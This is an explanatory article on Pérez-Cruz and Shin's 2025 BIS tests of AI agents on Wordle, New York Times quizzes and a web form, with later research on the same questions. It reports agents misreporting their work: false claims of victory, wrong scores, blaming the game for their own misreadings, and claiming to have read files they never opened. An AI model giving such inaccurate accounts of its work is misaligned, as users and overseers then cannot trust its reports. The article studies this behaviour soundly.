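# Pérez-Cruz and Shin's tests of AI agents on general tasks

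## The paper, its authors and their earlier birthday-puzzle test

On 21 February 2025 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, a working paper by Perez-Cruz and Shin. They tested whether AI agents, which are AI systems that operate a computer by themselves, could complete a whole task, including taking the small steps that people take without thinking and correcting their own mistakes. They had agents play three New York Times games and fill in an online form. The agents handled much of the work but often failed to notice or correct their mistakes, and they often reported success when they had failed.

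Central banks own the BIS, which is based in Basel, acts as their bank and carries out economic research for them. Its working papers give their authors' views, not necessarily those of the BIS, so the paper is not an official position on AI. Hyun Song Shin, an economist, joined the BIS in 2014 and headed its Monetary and Economic Department at the time of the paper. He has been Governor of the Bank of Korea since April 2026, as the BIS's *Statement on the appointment of Hyun Song Shin as Governor* (2026) records. His co-author, Fernando Perez-Cruz, also worked at the BIS.

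### The systems

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text, and often images, and produces text in reply to a prompt. Definitions of an AI agent vary, but Perez-Cruz and Shin use the term for an LLM that can operate a computer.

It does so in a loop. A controlling program takes a screenshot and passes it to the model together with the user's instruction. The model interprets the picture and returns an action, such as a click at a certain point or a string of letters to type. The program carries out that action and sends the model a new screenshot, continuing until the model signals that the job is finished. The model tracks the effects of its actions mainly through these screenshots. If a click misses a button, the only sign may be a second screenshot that looks just like the first.

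Most of the experiments used Claude Computer Use, the agent version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To separate mistakes in playing the game from mistakes in operating the computer, Pérez-Cruz and Shin also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an ordinary chatbot and OpenAI's o1, which is trained to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. In both cases, a person typed the guesses and supplied pictures of the game board. OpenAI released its own agent, Operator, on 23 January 2025, which left time for a brief trial.

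### Cheryl's birthday

A year earlier, Perez-Cruz and Shin had run a much smaller test that did not involve operating a computer. In *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models* (BIS Bulletin 83, 2024), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a well-known logic puzzle. Joseph Yeo had set it for a 2015 schools' mathematics contest in Singapore, adapting a puzzle that he later traced to a 2006 web page, according to *Cheryl's Birthday* (2017). It spread widely online and has its own Wikipedia page, so GPT-4's training data almost certainly included both the puzzle and its solution.

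Cheryl tells her friends Albert and Bernard that her birthday is one of ten dates:

| Month | Possible days |
|---|---|
| May | 15, 16, 19 |
| June | 17, 18 |
| July | 14, 16 |
| August | 14, 15, 17 |

She tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day, and each knows what kind of information the other has. Albert says he doesn't know the birthday, but he is sure Bernard doesn't know either. Bernard replies that he now knows it. Albert then says he knows it too.

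Albert's remark is the most informative. The days 18 and 19 each appear only once in the list, so Bernard would have known the date at once if Cheryl had told him either number. Albert can rule that out only if his month has neither day in the list. The list includes May 19 and June 18, so his month must be July or August, which eliminates five dates.

That leaves 14 and 16 July and 14, 15 and 17 August. Bernard can now name the date, so his day can't be the 14th, which appears in both months. The remaining dates are 16 July, 15 August and 17 August. Albert, who knows only the month, can then name the date too, so the month can't be August, which still has two possible dates. The birthday is therefore 16 July.

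Each step relies on knowledge about what someone else knows. Each also requires counterfactual reasoning, because the solver has to work out what a speaker could have said if Cheryl had told him something different. Shin had worked on the formal theory of such reasoning decades earlier, in a 1993 article on the logic of common knowledge.

### Six runs with GPT-4

Pérez-Cruz and Shin posed the puzzle three times in its original wording and three times in an altered version, clearing the model's memory after every run. The altered version kept the days and the pattern of dates but replaced May, June, July and August with October, January, April and December, so the answer became 16 April. It also renamed Cheryl as Jonnie, Albert as John and Bernard as Jon.

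GPT-4 solved the original puzzle all three times, explaining the solution in a different style each time. It did badly on the altered version. In the first run, it wrote that the birthday could not fall in May or June, although neither month was in the puzzle. It then ruled out 19 October and both January dates, kept 15 and 16 October, and answered 17 December. In the second run, it mentioned May and June again and gave another wrong answer. In the third, it reached the correct answer, 16 April, but through similarly faulty reasoning.

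Pérez-Cruz and Shin took this to show "a lack of true understanding of the underlying logic". They also objected that GPT-4 gave a definite date instead of stopping when its reasoning had broken down.

The stray months are good evidence that GPT-4 was drawing on its memory of the original. It is less clear how much more the six runs can show. If wording made no difference and four of the six runs happened to end on the right date, all three original runs would be among those four one time in five. The result is stronger when the reasoning is scored instead of the answer, since the three sound arguments would all fall in the original runs by chance only one time in twenty. But the three altered runs all used the same altered puzzle, which changed the names, the months and the order of the months together. The names Jonnie, John and Jon are also easy to mix up, and the puzzle depends on keeping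 track of who knows what. A version with three clearly different names would have been a fairer test of an "incidental" change.

Pérez-Cruz and Shin attribute GPT-4's incomplete elimination in the first altered run to a failure of counterfactual reasoning. But GPT-4 had correctly explained that two whole months could be discarded because each contained a day that would have given Jon the answer. It applied that reason to the original puzzle's months and then failed to carry it over fully to October and January. This is a serious error, but a narrower one than having no grasp of the logic.

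A larger version of the experiment followed in August 2024. *Understanding Logical Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (2024) describes testing GPT-4 on ten variants of the puzzle with new names, ten with new months, ten with new days and ten with a different pattern of dates, three times each. GPT-4 again solved the original every time. This time it also did quite well when only the names, months or days changed. With a new pattern of dates it solved none, and sometimes gave a date that was not on the list. GPT-4 may have changed in between, so this doesn't prove that the earlier result was a fluke. The study also points out that a wrong answer cannot show whether a model is unable to reason about a puzzle or is able to but recites a remembered solution instead. This bears directly on the bulletin's conclusion.

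One obvious way to separate the two would have been to ask GPT-4 to work step by step, which was already known to help. Perez-Cruz and Shin, in their *Online annex for "Testing the cognitive limits of large language models"*, say they did not try this or vary the setting that controls how random the answers are. They reply that better prompting would miss the point. They compare someone who adjusts a prompt until the right answer appears to a teacher who learns how to question a pupil to get the best answers. Real questions, they argue, are open-ended, and the person asking often finds out what is missing only while trying to answer. In their view, a model that always produces an answer, even when none is available, remains unreliable however well the user phrases the question.

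This seems right as a point about reliability, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell when the prompt needs more work. It is a weaker defence of the claim about understanding. An instruction to go step by step contains no information about birthdays, so if it had been enough to produce sound arguments, the model would already have had the ability to produce them.

### Altered puzzles since then

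Pérez-Cruz and Shin wrote that they expected the flaw to disappear soon, because the correct analysis would enter the training text of later models once their bulletin was online. Researchers have since tested newer models on many altered puzzles, and the results depend on what was altered.

*Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) contains the test most similar to the birthday test. It uses puzzles in which each member of a group sees the others' status but not their own, and must deduce it from a public announcement and several rounds of replies. In the classic version, children work out whether their own foreheads are muddy. The researchers wrote new stories with the same logic, such as gymnasts working out whether they have reached a final. Separately, they let each person see only a random selection of the others, so the familiar solution no longer applied. The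 scores below are macro F1, which averages performance over the "yes" and "no" cases and equals 1 when every answer is right.

| Model | Classic story, usual view | New story, usual view | Classic story, random view | New story, random view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3, thinking version | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

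Changing only the story, which is roughly what the bulletin did with its new names and months, made no difference to these three reasoning models, but a new structure of knowledge lowered all their scores. Reliance on a remembered pattern can't explain the whole drop, because the random-view puzzles are harder in themselves. GPT-5's lower score on the classic stories is better evidence of such reliance, since the logic was identical and only the familiarity of the setting differed.

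So Pérez-Cruz and Shin's prediction held up for changes of wording, but probably not for the reason they gave. Memorising the bulletin's analysis would help a model with the puzzle about Jonnie and 16 April, but not with one about gymnasts. A likelier cause is that models are trained to reason at length before they answer, so they do by default the step-by-step work that the bulletin left out. A comparison in *PHANTOM RECALL*, by Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), supports this. They took 25 classic puzzles, on which leading models were close to perfect, and wrote 149 variants with different answers. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of the variants, while GPT-4o, which does not reason at length first, solved 29.5%. o3 alone solved 48 variants, and GPT-4o alone solved three. The two models differ in other ways too, but the gap is large.

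Even so, o3 missed two variants in five. In 2025, models still made mistakes when a changed problem kept its familiar wording, even if the change made the problem easier. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 famous puzzles until the answers were obvious. In one, two chameleons of different colours both change to a third colour when they meet, and the question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour. They can't if the three groups start at 13, 15 and 17, but they can at 15, 15 and 17, because the two equal groups can pair off. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% on the originals to 62.9% on the easy versions, and o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. Every model tested improved when the researchers moved a subset of the easy versions into unfamiliar settings, which showed that the models could do the reasoning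 but were misled by the resemblance to a famous puzzle.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, found the same thing with riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models averaged 84.9% on real riddles and 50.7% on altered ones, while people scored 50.5% and 80.5%. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the worse it tended to do on the altered version. None of the models used extended reasoning, so these figures are weak evidence of how reasoning models perform with it. Even without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 91% across the two sets.

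By late 2026, models failed easy questions much less often. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 sets of four simple questions that differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a set counted only if the model answered all four versions correctly on four tries each. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models tested.

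Models have also improved on hard logic puzzles that have no famous solution to recall. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved none of a set of 200 very hard Sudokus. In October Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of a sample of 50. On 14 of the 23 puzzles it missed, it ran out of its text allowance before answering, rather than giving the kind of confident wrong answer GPT-4 gave in 2024.

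### From a text puzzle to whole tasks

By the time of their 2025 paper, Pérez-Cruz and Shin had come to doubt single, well-defined test questions. They argued that researchers would eventually master any such test without having shown that a model could do a job with many parts. They turned to general tasks, meaning whole jobs that need several different abilities. Wordle is a small example. A player has six guesses at a five-letter word, and coloured tiles show how close each guess came. An agent has to find the site, close the banners, type a valid word, read the colours and delete any entry that the game rejects. Pérez-Cruz and Shin call minor steps like these ancillary subtasks, and they were more interested in them than in whether the model was good at guessing words.

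Pérez-Cruz and Shin also used a larger sample in the 2025 paper. Instead of running a single puzzle six times, they gave 63 daily Wordle puzzles, dated 10 November 2024 to 12 January 2025, to Claude Computer Use, the Claude chatbot and o1. They also tried more detailed prompts, which partly answers the objection to the bulletin. The rest of the paper still consists of a few trials: one Face Quiz, two games of Flashback, two word games with Operator and one online form.

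Both papers examine whether a model can recognise when it doesn't know something. In 2024 the authors complained that GPT-4 went on to give an answer after its reasoning had failed, and in 2025 that agents "fail to know what they don't know". They don't present the second paper as a sequel, though. They cite the bulletin once, in the literature review, among other works on models that struggle with seemingly simple tasks. The continuity is inferred from the papers' shared themes.

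Wordle is better suited to that question. Cheryl's puzzle gives the solver no feedback and asks for a date without offering the option of reporting failure, so GPT-4 could detect a mistake only by checking its own argument. Wordle shows the result of every guess. If an agent announces a win while the last row still has grey or yellow tiles, the board shows that the claim is false, and Pérez-Cruz and Shin could count how often that happened.

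## Wordle: 63 puzzles in three set-ups

After each valid guess in Wordle, the game colours the five tiles: green for a letter in the right position, yellow for a letter that belongs elsewhere in the hidden word, and grey for a letter that isn't in it. If the answer were PLANT, the guess STARE would turn the A green, the T yellow and the other three letters grey. When an entry is too short or isn't a word, its letters stay on the row in black on white, and the player has to delete them before trying another word.

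Pérez-Cruz and Shin gave all three systems the same 63 puzzles, one for each day of the test period except 24 December. Claude Computer Use played on the newspaper's website from one short prompt that left out the rules, which the model had already learned from its training data. The researchers stepped in only once per game, after the first guess, to centre the page so the whole board was visible.

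Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 played as chatbots. Their longer prompt explained, among other things, that black letters on a white background meant an invalid word. After each guess they received a screenshot cropped to the board's six rows of five tiles, so they didn't have to close banners or click anything.

| Outcome | Claude Computer Use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (chatbot) | o1 (chatbot) |
|---|---|---|---|
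| Solved the puzzle | 17 | 34 | 50 |
| Falsely reported success | 42 | 16 | 5 |
| Recognised that it had lost | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Gave up after an invalid entry | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Complained that the feedback was wrong | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Recovered from an error but ran out of tries | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 63 | 63 | 63 |

The gaps in the first row are too large to be put down to luck. The second row matters more to anyone who would leave an agent unsupervised. Claude Computer Use announced a win in 59 games but had won only 17 of them (29%). If the chatbots also announced every game they solved, 68% of Sonnet's announced wins and 91% of o1's were real.

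### Playing on the website

Claude Computer Use handled the steps before the game well. It found the page, accepted the privacy preferences and the updated terms, clicked the play button and closed the instructions. Sometimes it tried "continue" on the terms banner first, saw that this didn't work, and dealt with the privacy banner before trying again. When a click had no effect, it clicked again, and in rare cases it reloaded the page. Pérez-Cruz and Shin couldn't tell whether those clicks had missed the buttons or the site had failed to register them. They considered Claude's recovery more important, because such resilience would let an agent work on websites not designed for it.

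Claude recovered much less well once it had typed a bad guess. On 29 December it opened with STARE, PLAID and FANCY. The A turned yellow in the first two words and green in the third, and every other letter turned grey. Claude read these colours correctly, but in PLAID it had left the A in third position, which STARE had just ruled out, while stating that it had moved the letter.

Claude's fourth guess was WALK, which has only four letters. It wrongly reported that all four letters were grey and typed MASH without deleting WALK. The M filled the fifth tile, so the row read WALKM and had no room for the other letters. Claude then proposed DASH, MATCH and HAPPY, but none appeared on the board because WALKM was still there. Claude declared that it had won with HAPPY.

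Claude read the first three rows of this game correctly but then failed to use what it had read, so poor vision can't explain its mistakes. It guessed HAPPY, which contains a P and a Y, after the board had ruled out both letters. The four guesses before it also contained letters that had already turned grey: L in WALK, S in MASH, D and S in DASH, and T and C in MATCH.

Sixteen games ended this way, with an invalid word on the board and a claim of victory. Telling Claude in the prompt to delete incorrect letters didn't help. Claude wrongly announced a win before its sixth guess in 19 other games, and on the sixth in seven. It recognised that it had lost four games when it saw the correct word, which the game displays after a sixth wrong guess. The answer was presumably also on the screen in the seven games it wrongly claimed to have won on the sixth guess.

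Misreading colours was a problem in other games. On 12 January, Claude wrongly read the A in its second word as green. A green letter should stay where it is, but Claude moved the A to fourth position in the next word. It then misread the first A in its fourth and fifth words as yellow, and claimed a win after the sixth. In this game, it is hard to separate Claude's misreading of the colours from its poor use of what it read.

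### o1 and the tiles it misread

As a chatbot, Sonnet solved twice as many puzzles as Claude Computer Use and never claimed to have won with an invalid word. It still falsely claimed 16 wins, so operating a computer was not the only cause of the false reports.

o1 was far better at the game itself. Perez-Cruz and Shin judged it comparable to a skilled human player when the feedback it received was perfect. It solved 47 of its 50 puzzles without any error, and in the other three it put a letter in the wrong place and then recovered. On 13 December, after three guesses, it had fixed an O and a final ER but saw that too many words still fitted to try them one by one. It spent its fourth guess on a word that couldn't be the answer but would test several of the missing letters at once, a tactic that human players usually take time to learn.

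o1's failures mostly began with a misread tile. If o1 takes a yellow letter for a grey one, it rules out every word containing that letter, including the answer, and eventually no word fits all the clues. In seven games it reached such a contradiction and reported that the feedback was wrong. The game had supplied only a picture, which o1 had turned into a list of colours itself. It then relied on that list and never checked it against the picture.

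o1 failed differently from Claude. Its output alerted the user to a problem, which is more useful than a false claim of victory, but attributed the problem to other causes instead of its own misreading.

### How small errors add up

o1 misread fewer than 2% of letters, yet it failed in 13 of 63 games, or about 21%. A simple illustration, which is not the paper's own calculation, shows how a small error rate can do so much damage. Suppose a game requires the model to read 20 tiles, or four guesses of five letters, and the model misreads each tile independently with probability 1.15%. The chance that it reads all 20 correctly is 0.9885 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is about 79%. The remaining 21% of games contain at least one misreading.

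The 1.15% is just the rate that fits o1's results. At 2%, a third of games would contain a misreading. To keep that share below 1%, the model could misread no more than about one tile in 2,000. These calculations simplify real games, since some misreadings do no harm and a model that confuses two shades on one row may well do so again on the next.

The same arithmetic applies to current models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the test of easy questions described earlier, Kelly and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered 94.1% of questions correctly on a single try and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8%, a gap of less than four points. The gap grew to almost sixteen points, with scores of 76.6% and 92.4%, when a model had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each.

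Vision is still the weakest area. One of the test's colour questions asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, which is close to what Wordle requires. On the strict measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on visual questions, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored only 62.4%. More reasoning doesn't help much on visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort down from high to low, its score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones. That fits o1's record in Wordle, where it reasoned very well but still misread a tile. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

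These scores don't show how often a 2026 model would misread a Wordle board. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the error rate on their test is higher than it would be on everyday images. Large coloured squares on a plain background are probably among the easier things to read, and current models may well make almost no mistakes on them.

### False reports of success since 2025

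Pérez-Cruz and Shin found the false claims of victory particularly worrying and wrote that developers must fix this problem before anyone trusts such models to work autonomously. Agents have since become much more capable, but they still often claim success when they fail.

The closest recent comparison comes from Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*. They ran a screenshot-based agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of jobs in ordinary desktop programs. The agent averaged 82.9 points, against a human reference score of 72.4. It failed 71 tasks and claimed success in 64 of them, or 90%. Claude Computer Use falsely claimed success in 42 of its 46 failed Wordle games, or 91%. The newer agent could also end a task by declaring failure, but it never did in about 9,100 calls to the model.

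The newer agent's claims of success were still much more reliable. Of its 331 claims, 267 (81%) were true, compared with 29% of Claude's. It would mislead a user less often, but only because it fails less often. Wordle and OSWorld are very different tasks, so the near-identical shares of 90% and 91% are partly coincidence.

False reports are also common in work that involves no pictures. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a company's payment code or a collection of mathematical proofs. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs it claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The agent's own record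 of its actions contradicted the false claims. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

Smyth and colleagues designed these tasks to be long and tedious because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Rates from ordinary use are lower, though still high. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that programming agents had given to real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24%. This figure covers all reports, including those on successful work, so it isn't comparable with the 90% above. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69.3% overstated how far the task had succeeded. *Babysitting AI Agents*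 (2026) studied users' own accounts of failures and found that 10.3% involved an agent misreporting what it had done.

How often agents falsely claim success seems to depend heavily on the setting. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined simulated customer-service work. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, but in only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem had gone away. Only the telecom tasks had this check, so something else about them could explain the difference. If the check is the cause, Wordle is puzzling, because the board showed Claude the result after every valid guess. A visible result may do little to prevent false claims unless someone other than the agent looks at it.

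Smyth and colleagues suggest that training is to blame. If the people or programs that grade a model's work can't easily tell finished work from a convincing report of it, training will reward the report. They didn't test this explanation, but they point out that OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by its o3 model. To reduce such claims, OpenAI began training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews.

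### The dispute over "self-awareness"

Pérez-Cruz and Shin conclude that the agents "lack the self-awareness to recognise consistently when their answers are incorrect". This goes further than the results in the table, because poor vision is an obvious alternative explanation. A player who mistakenly sees five green tiles will announce a win, however self-aware they are. o1 played excellently when it had perfect feedback, which shows how much depended on reading the board.

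But vision can explain only some of the false reports. In Claude's 16 games with an invalid word on the board, the row with that word had no coloured tiles to misread. Even o1's five false wins are hard to explain this way, because a model would have to misread every wrong tile in a losing row as green. With a 2% error rate and independent errors, that would happen on one row in 50 if one tile were wrong, and on one in 2,500 if two were. Even if every game had included one row with a single wrong tile, o1 would have made only about one such mistake in 63 games. Either its misreadings clustered on nearly finished boards, or it sometimes reported a win without reading the row carefully.

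The chatbot made fewer colour errors than the agent, but the comparison can't show why, because the chatbot also had a fuller prompt, a larger and cleaner picture, and no mouse or keyboard to control. Pérez-Cruz and Shin credit the picture, which is plausible, but they didn't test its effect separately, as they could have by giving the chatbot screenshots of the whole page. The comparison between Sonnet and o1 is better controlled, since both had the same prompt and pictures, but the models differ both in how well they read images and in how well they reason.

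The paper also has no human results. Pérez-Cruz and Shin respond to the point about vision by arguing that errors are inevitable and what matters is recovering from them. They say a person who found the clues contradictory would look at the board again and spot the mistake. This is surely true of most people playing Wordle, but nobody measured how often they misread a tile or claim a win too soon. People do make mistakes on easy tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues dropped the questions that most volunteers found hard. Individual volunteers answered the remaining questions correctly 90.8% of the time, and Kelly and colleagues attributed every miss to human error.

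Looking again would not always help a model. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the models' shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts. A second look can catch an occasional slip, but not a misreading that the model makes every time. For that, the model would need a different kind of check, such as zooming in on the tile or working out which single misreading would explain why the clues conflict.

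Pérez-Cruz and Shin have better support for the narrower claim that agents don't reliably check their conclusions against the evidence they have. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of long programming projects, describes a case much like o1's complaints about the feedback. Claude Fable 5.1 was updating old code when a checking tool it ran flagged 11 faulty methods, which the model judged acceptable. Across the models tested, agents reported the work complete and mentioned no problem in 52% of failed steps.

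It is more doubtful that "self-awareness" is the right name for what is missing. In the desktop tasks, Kumar and colleagues found that the agent often mentioned trouble in its written reasoning before claiming success. In one failed run it wrote that it had been "going in circles", and in another that it should declare the task infeasible, but both times it then reported the task as done. Such remarks also appeared in 45% of successful runs, so they are not a clear sign that the agent knew it had failed. But they do suggest that it sometimes had the relevant information and didn't include it in the final report. The same system correctly refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks when a separate step checked, before any work began, whether each task could be done. The agent therefore has some capacity to recognise its limits, but whether it uses that capacity seems to depend heavily on the system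 making the model check.

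## Face Quiz, Flashback and the Operator trials

Claude lost at Wordle both because it guessed poorly and because it handled the website poorly. The other two New York Times games, Face Quiz and Flashback, make it easier to tell the two problems apart because they depend mainly on knowledge. Pérez-Cruz and Shin ran each game only once or twice, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

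### Face Quiz: one run

The Face Quiz is an end-of-year quiz in which the player names the subjects of 52 photographs. The player types a name and clicks "submit", and can click "I need a hint" first for a written clue. Only subscribers can play, so the researchers logged in and left the rest to Claude Computer Use.

Claude identified 37 of the 52 faces. It needed no hint for 29, used a hint to confirm its guess for two, and needed one to identify the other six. Pérez-Cruz and Shin excuse some of the 15 errors because Claude's training data ended in April 2023. For example, it mistook Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president in 2024, for the actor Jon Voight. They find it harder to excuse confusing Denzel Washington with Idris Elba.

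Pérez-Cruz and Shin also count Claude's answer for the basketball player Caitlin Clark among the worst errors, though the mistake was reasonable. The hint described her as Rookie of the Year, and Claude answered Aliyah Boston, who plays for the same team and won that award in autumn 2023. That answer suggests that Claude's training data extended past April of that year.

The hint button is also a small test of whether an agent recognizes when it doesn't know an answer. Claude got six photographs right after a hint and 15 wrong, so it needed help with 21. The hint failed in three cases, so Claude apparently asked for help with only nine of the 21 and gave a wrong name for the other 12 without asking. Pérez-Cruz and Shin don't make this point. They rate Claude's handling of the quiz highly, and they are right as far as the mechanics go.

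Claude made two mistakes in operating the page. At the start it replied that it couldn't see the "play" button, then took another screenshot and found it. At picture 21 it entered a name, but either its click missed "submit" or the button failed, and the same photograph stayed on the screen. Claude treated it as the next picture and typed a second name after the first. The box now held both Jemima Montag, an Australian race walker, and Dean Phillips, an American politician. The photograph showed Rachael Gunn, an Australian breakdancer. On the Wordle site, Claude had repeated clicks that had no effect, so it could sometimes spot an unchanged screen, but not consistently.

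### Flashback: two runs

Flashback is a weekly history quiz. Eight events appear one at a time, and the player uses the mouse to place each on a timeline, then clicks again to confirm. A correct placement earns three points for each of the first four events and four for each of the last four, for a maximum of 28. A near miss earns one point.

Claude played on 7 and 19 January 2025. Both times it found the game, read the instructions, understood the controls and correctly worked out where every event belonged. But once the timeline held more than three or four events, it put each new one too low. Players can check the events above and below and move the new one before confirming, but Claude never did. It also did not notice when the next event was ready, so the researchers had to tell it.

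On 7 January Claude scored 16 out of 28. A player would get the same score by placing the first four events correctly, for 12 points, and narrowly missing the last four, for another four points. Claude may therefore have lost the other 12 points only because of where it clicked, which would make this the paper's clearest case of an agent failing a task despite having the right answer.

Claude reacted to its mistakes differently in the two games. On 7 January it took its single point as a sign of success and congratulated itself. On 19 January it recognised that one point meant a misplaced event, but kept misplacing them. The second reaction is stronger evidence that it couldn't learn from errors, because it had understood what was wrong. Its errors all went in the same direction, so aiming a little higher would have helped. Imprecise pointer control might explain the errors, but not why Claude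 never checked the position before confirming.

Claude also misreported both scores. On 7 January it announced 20 points and no errors, but a game without errors earns 28. On 19 January it reported 12 out of 32. Eight events at four points each would be worth 32.

### Operator: two word games and a form

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its articles. Because of that dispute, OpenAI's agent Operator, which ran on GPT-4o, couldn't open the newspaper's games. On 28 January 2025, Pérez-Cruz and Shin instead had it play two games on Wordly, a free Wordle clone.

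In one game, Pérez-Cruz and Shin told Operator only to visit the page and play. After 17 minutes and four words, it gave up and stated that it had finished. In the other game, they added detailed instructions like those they had given the chatbots. After eight minutes, Operator declared that the game was over and that the top word was the answer, but the tiles didn't match the prompt's description of a win, and Operator had not yet entered a valid sixth word.

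Operator picked letters by clicking the game's on-screen keys, and it often hit the wrong one. It was better than Claude at noticing this, and it deleted the wrong letters with the computer's keyboard. It could have typed its letters on that keyboard too, but it kept using the mouse. Operator gave no reasons for its moves, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it misread the colours or failed to move letters to new positions.

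Perez-Cruz and Shin had originally made the online form, a Google form with simple questions in various formats, for Claude. By their account, Claude's constitution, the written principles that Anthropic trains it to follow, doesn't allow it to fill in Google forms, because these are meant only for humans. They gave the form to Operator instead, once. It handled the mechanics well, and they suggest that it had met such forms in training. It made five errors:

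1. It treated an equilateral triangle as merely isosceles and entered the wrong area. The correct answer was √3 × d².
2. It solved a linear equation wrongly, giving 5/7 instead of 1.
3. On the score sheet it entered 0 instead of 1 and 2 instead of 3, although it had earlier worked out the 3 correctly.
4. It took a word from the fifth row when the question concerned the third column.
5. It counted four A's where there were six.

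Pérez-Cruz and Shin concede that the triangle question could be ambiguous, though they think most people would calculate the area of the whole triangle, not half. They believe Operator could have avoided most of the errors by reviewing its answers before entering them or moving on, as students learn to do in exams.

That is plausible for the lost 3 and the misplaced word, and putting 5/7 back into the equation would have shown that it was wrong. But a second count of the A's might have gone wrong in the same way as the first, since language models have long been poor at counting letters. Pérez-Cruz and Shin didn't test their view by running the form again with an instruction to check each answer.

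A later result suggests that checking can help a lot. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on BenchCAD, in which a model writes code to reproduce the shape of an industrial part from pictures. The average overlap with the true shape, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.437 without tools and 0.843 with tools that let the model inspect and revise its attempts. Such tools also help in other ways, so checking may not account for the whole gain.

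Operator's two losses are too few to estimate how often it would have won. An agent that wins three games in four would still lose two in a row about one time in 16. The losses also do not show that Operator was worse than Claude, because the website, the words and one of the prompts were different, and Pérez-Cruz and Shin warn against a direct comparison. A single run can show that an error is possible, and an error that keeps recurring is unlikely to be chance. Claude repeatedly misplaced events in Flashback on both days, so that fault was probably systematic. The mix-up at picture 21 happened once in 52 photographs and may have been bad luck.

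### Learning new games: ARC-AGI-3

Agents have improved greatly since these trials. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a player must learn by playing, most directly challenges the claim that they can't experiment and learn from errors. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, describes it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The games are abstract and turn-based, with no instructions or stated goal. The agent has to try actions, see what changes, infer the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and people can solve all of them. For each level, the foundation set the human baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished it. An agent's score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs.

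Buntz reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (2026) that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. In the results published with its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI listed scores of 99.9% for Astra, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories so that Astra could reuse earlier work.

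| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did almost as well at no reasoning effort as at the highest settings. Access to its earlier work evidently mattered far more than thinking longer before each move.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. The criticism is fair if the aim is to compare models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It matters less to whether agents can learn from experience, because even 62.7% would be out of reach for an agent that couldn't learn by trying things. A person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and OpenAI says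 its settings are closer to real use and don't specifically target the benchmark.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In a separate trial that let it write programs, Astra played a maze game with guards and moving patrols, and wrote one program solely to compare its predictions with what happened. Claude needed that kind of check in Flashback, where each new event landed too low.

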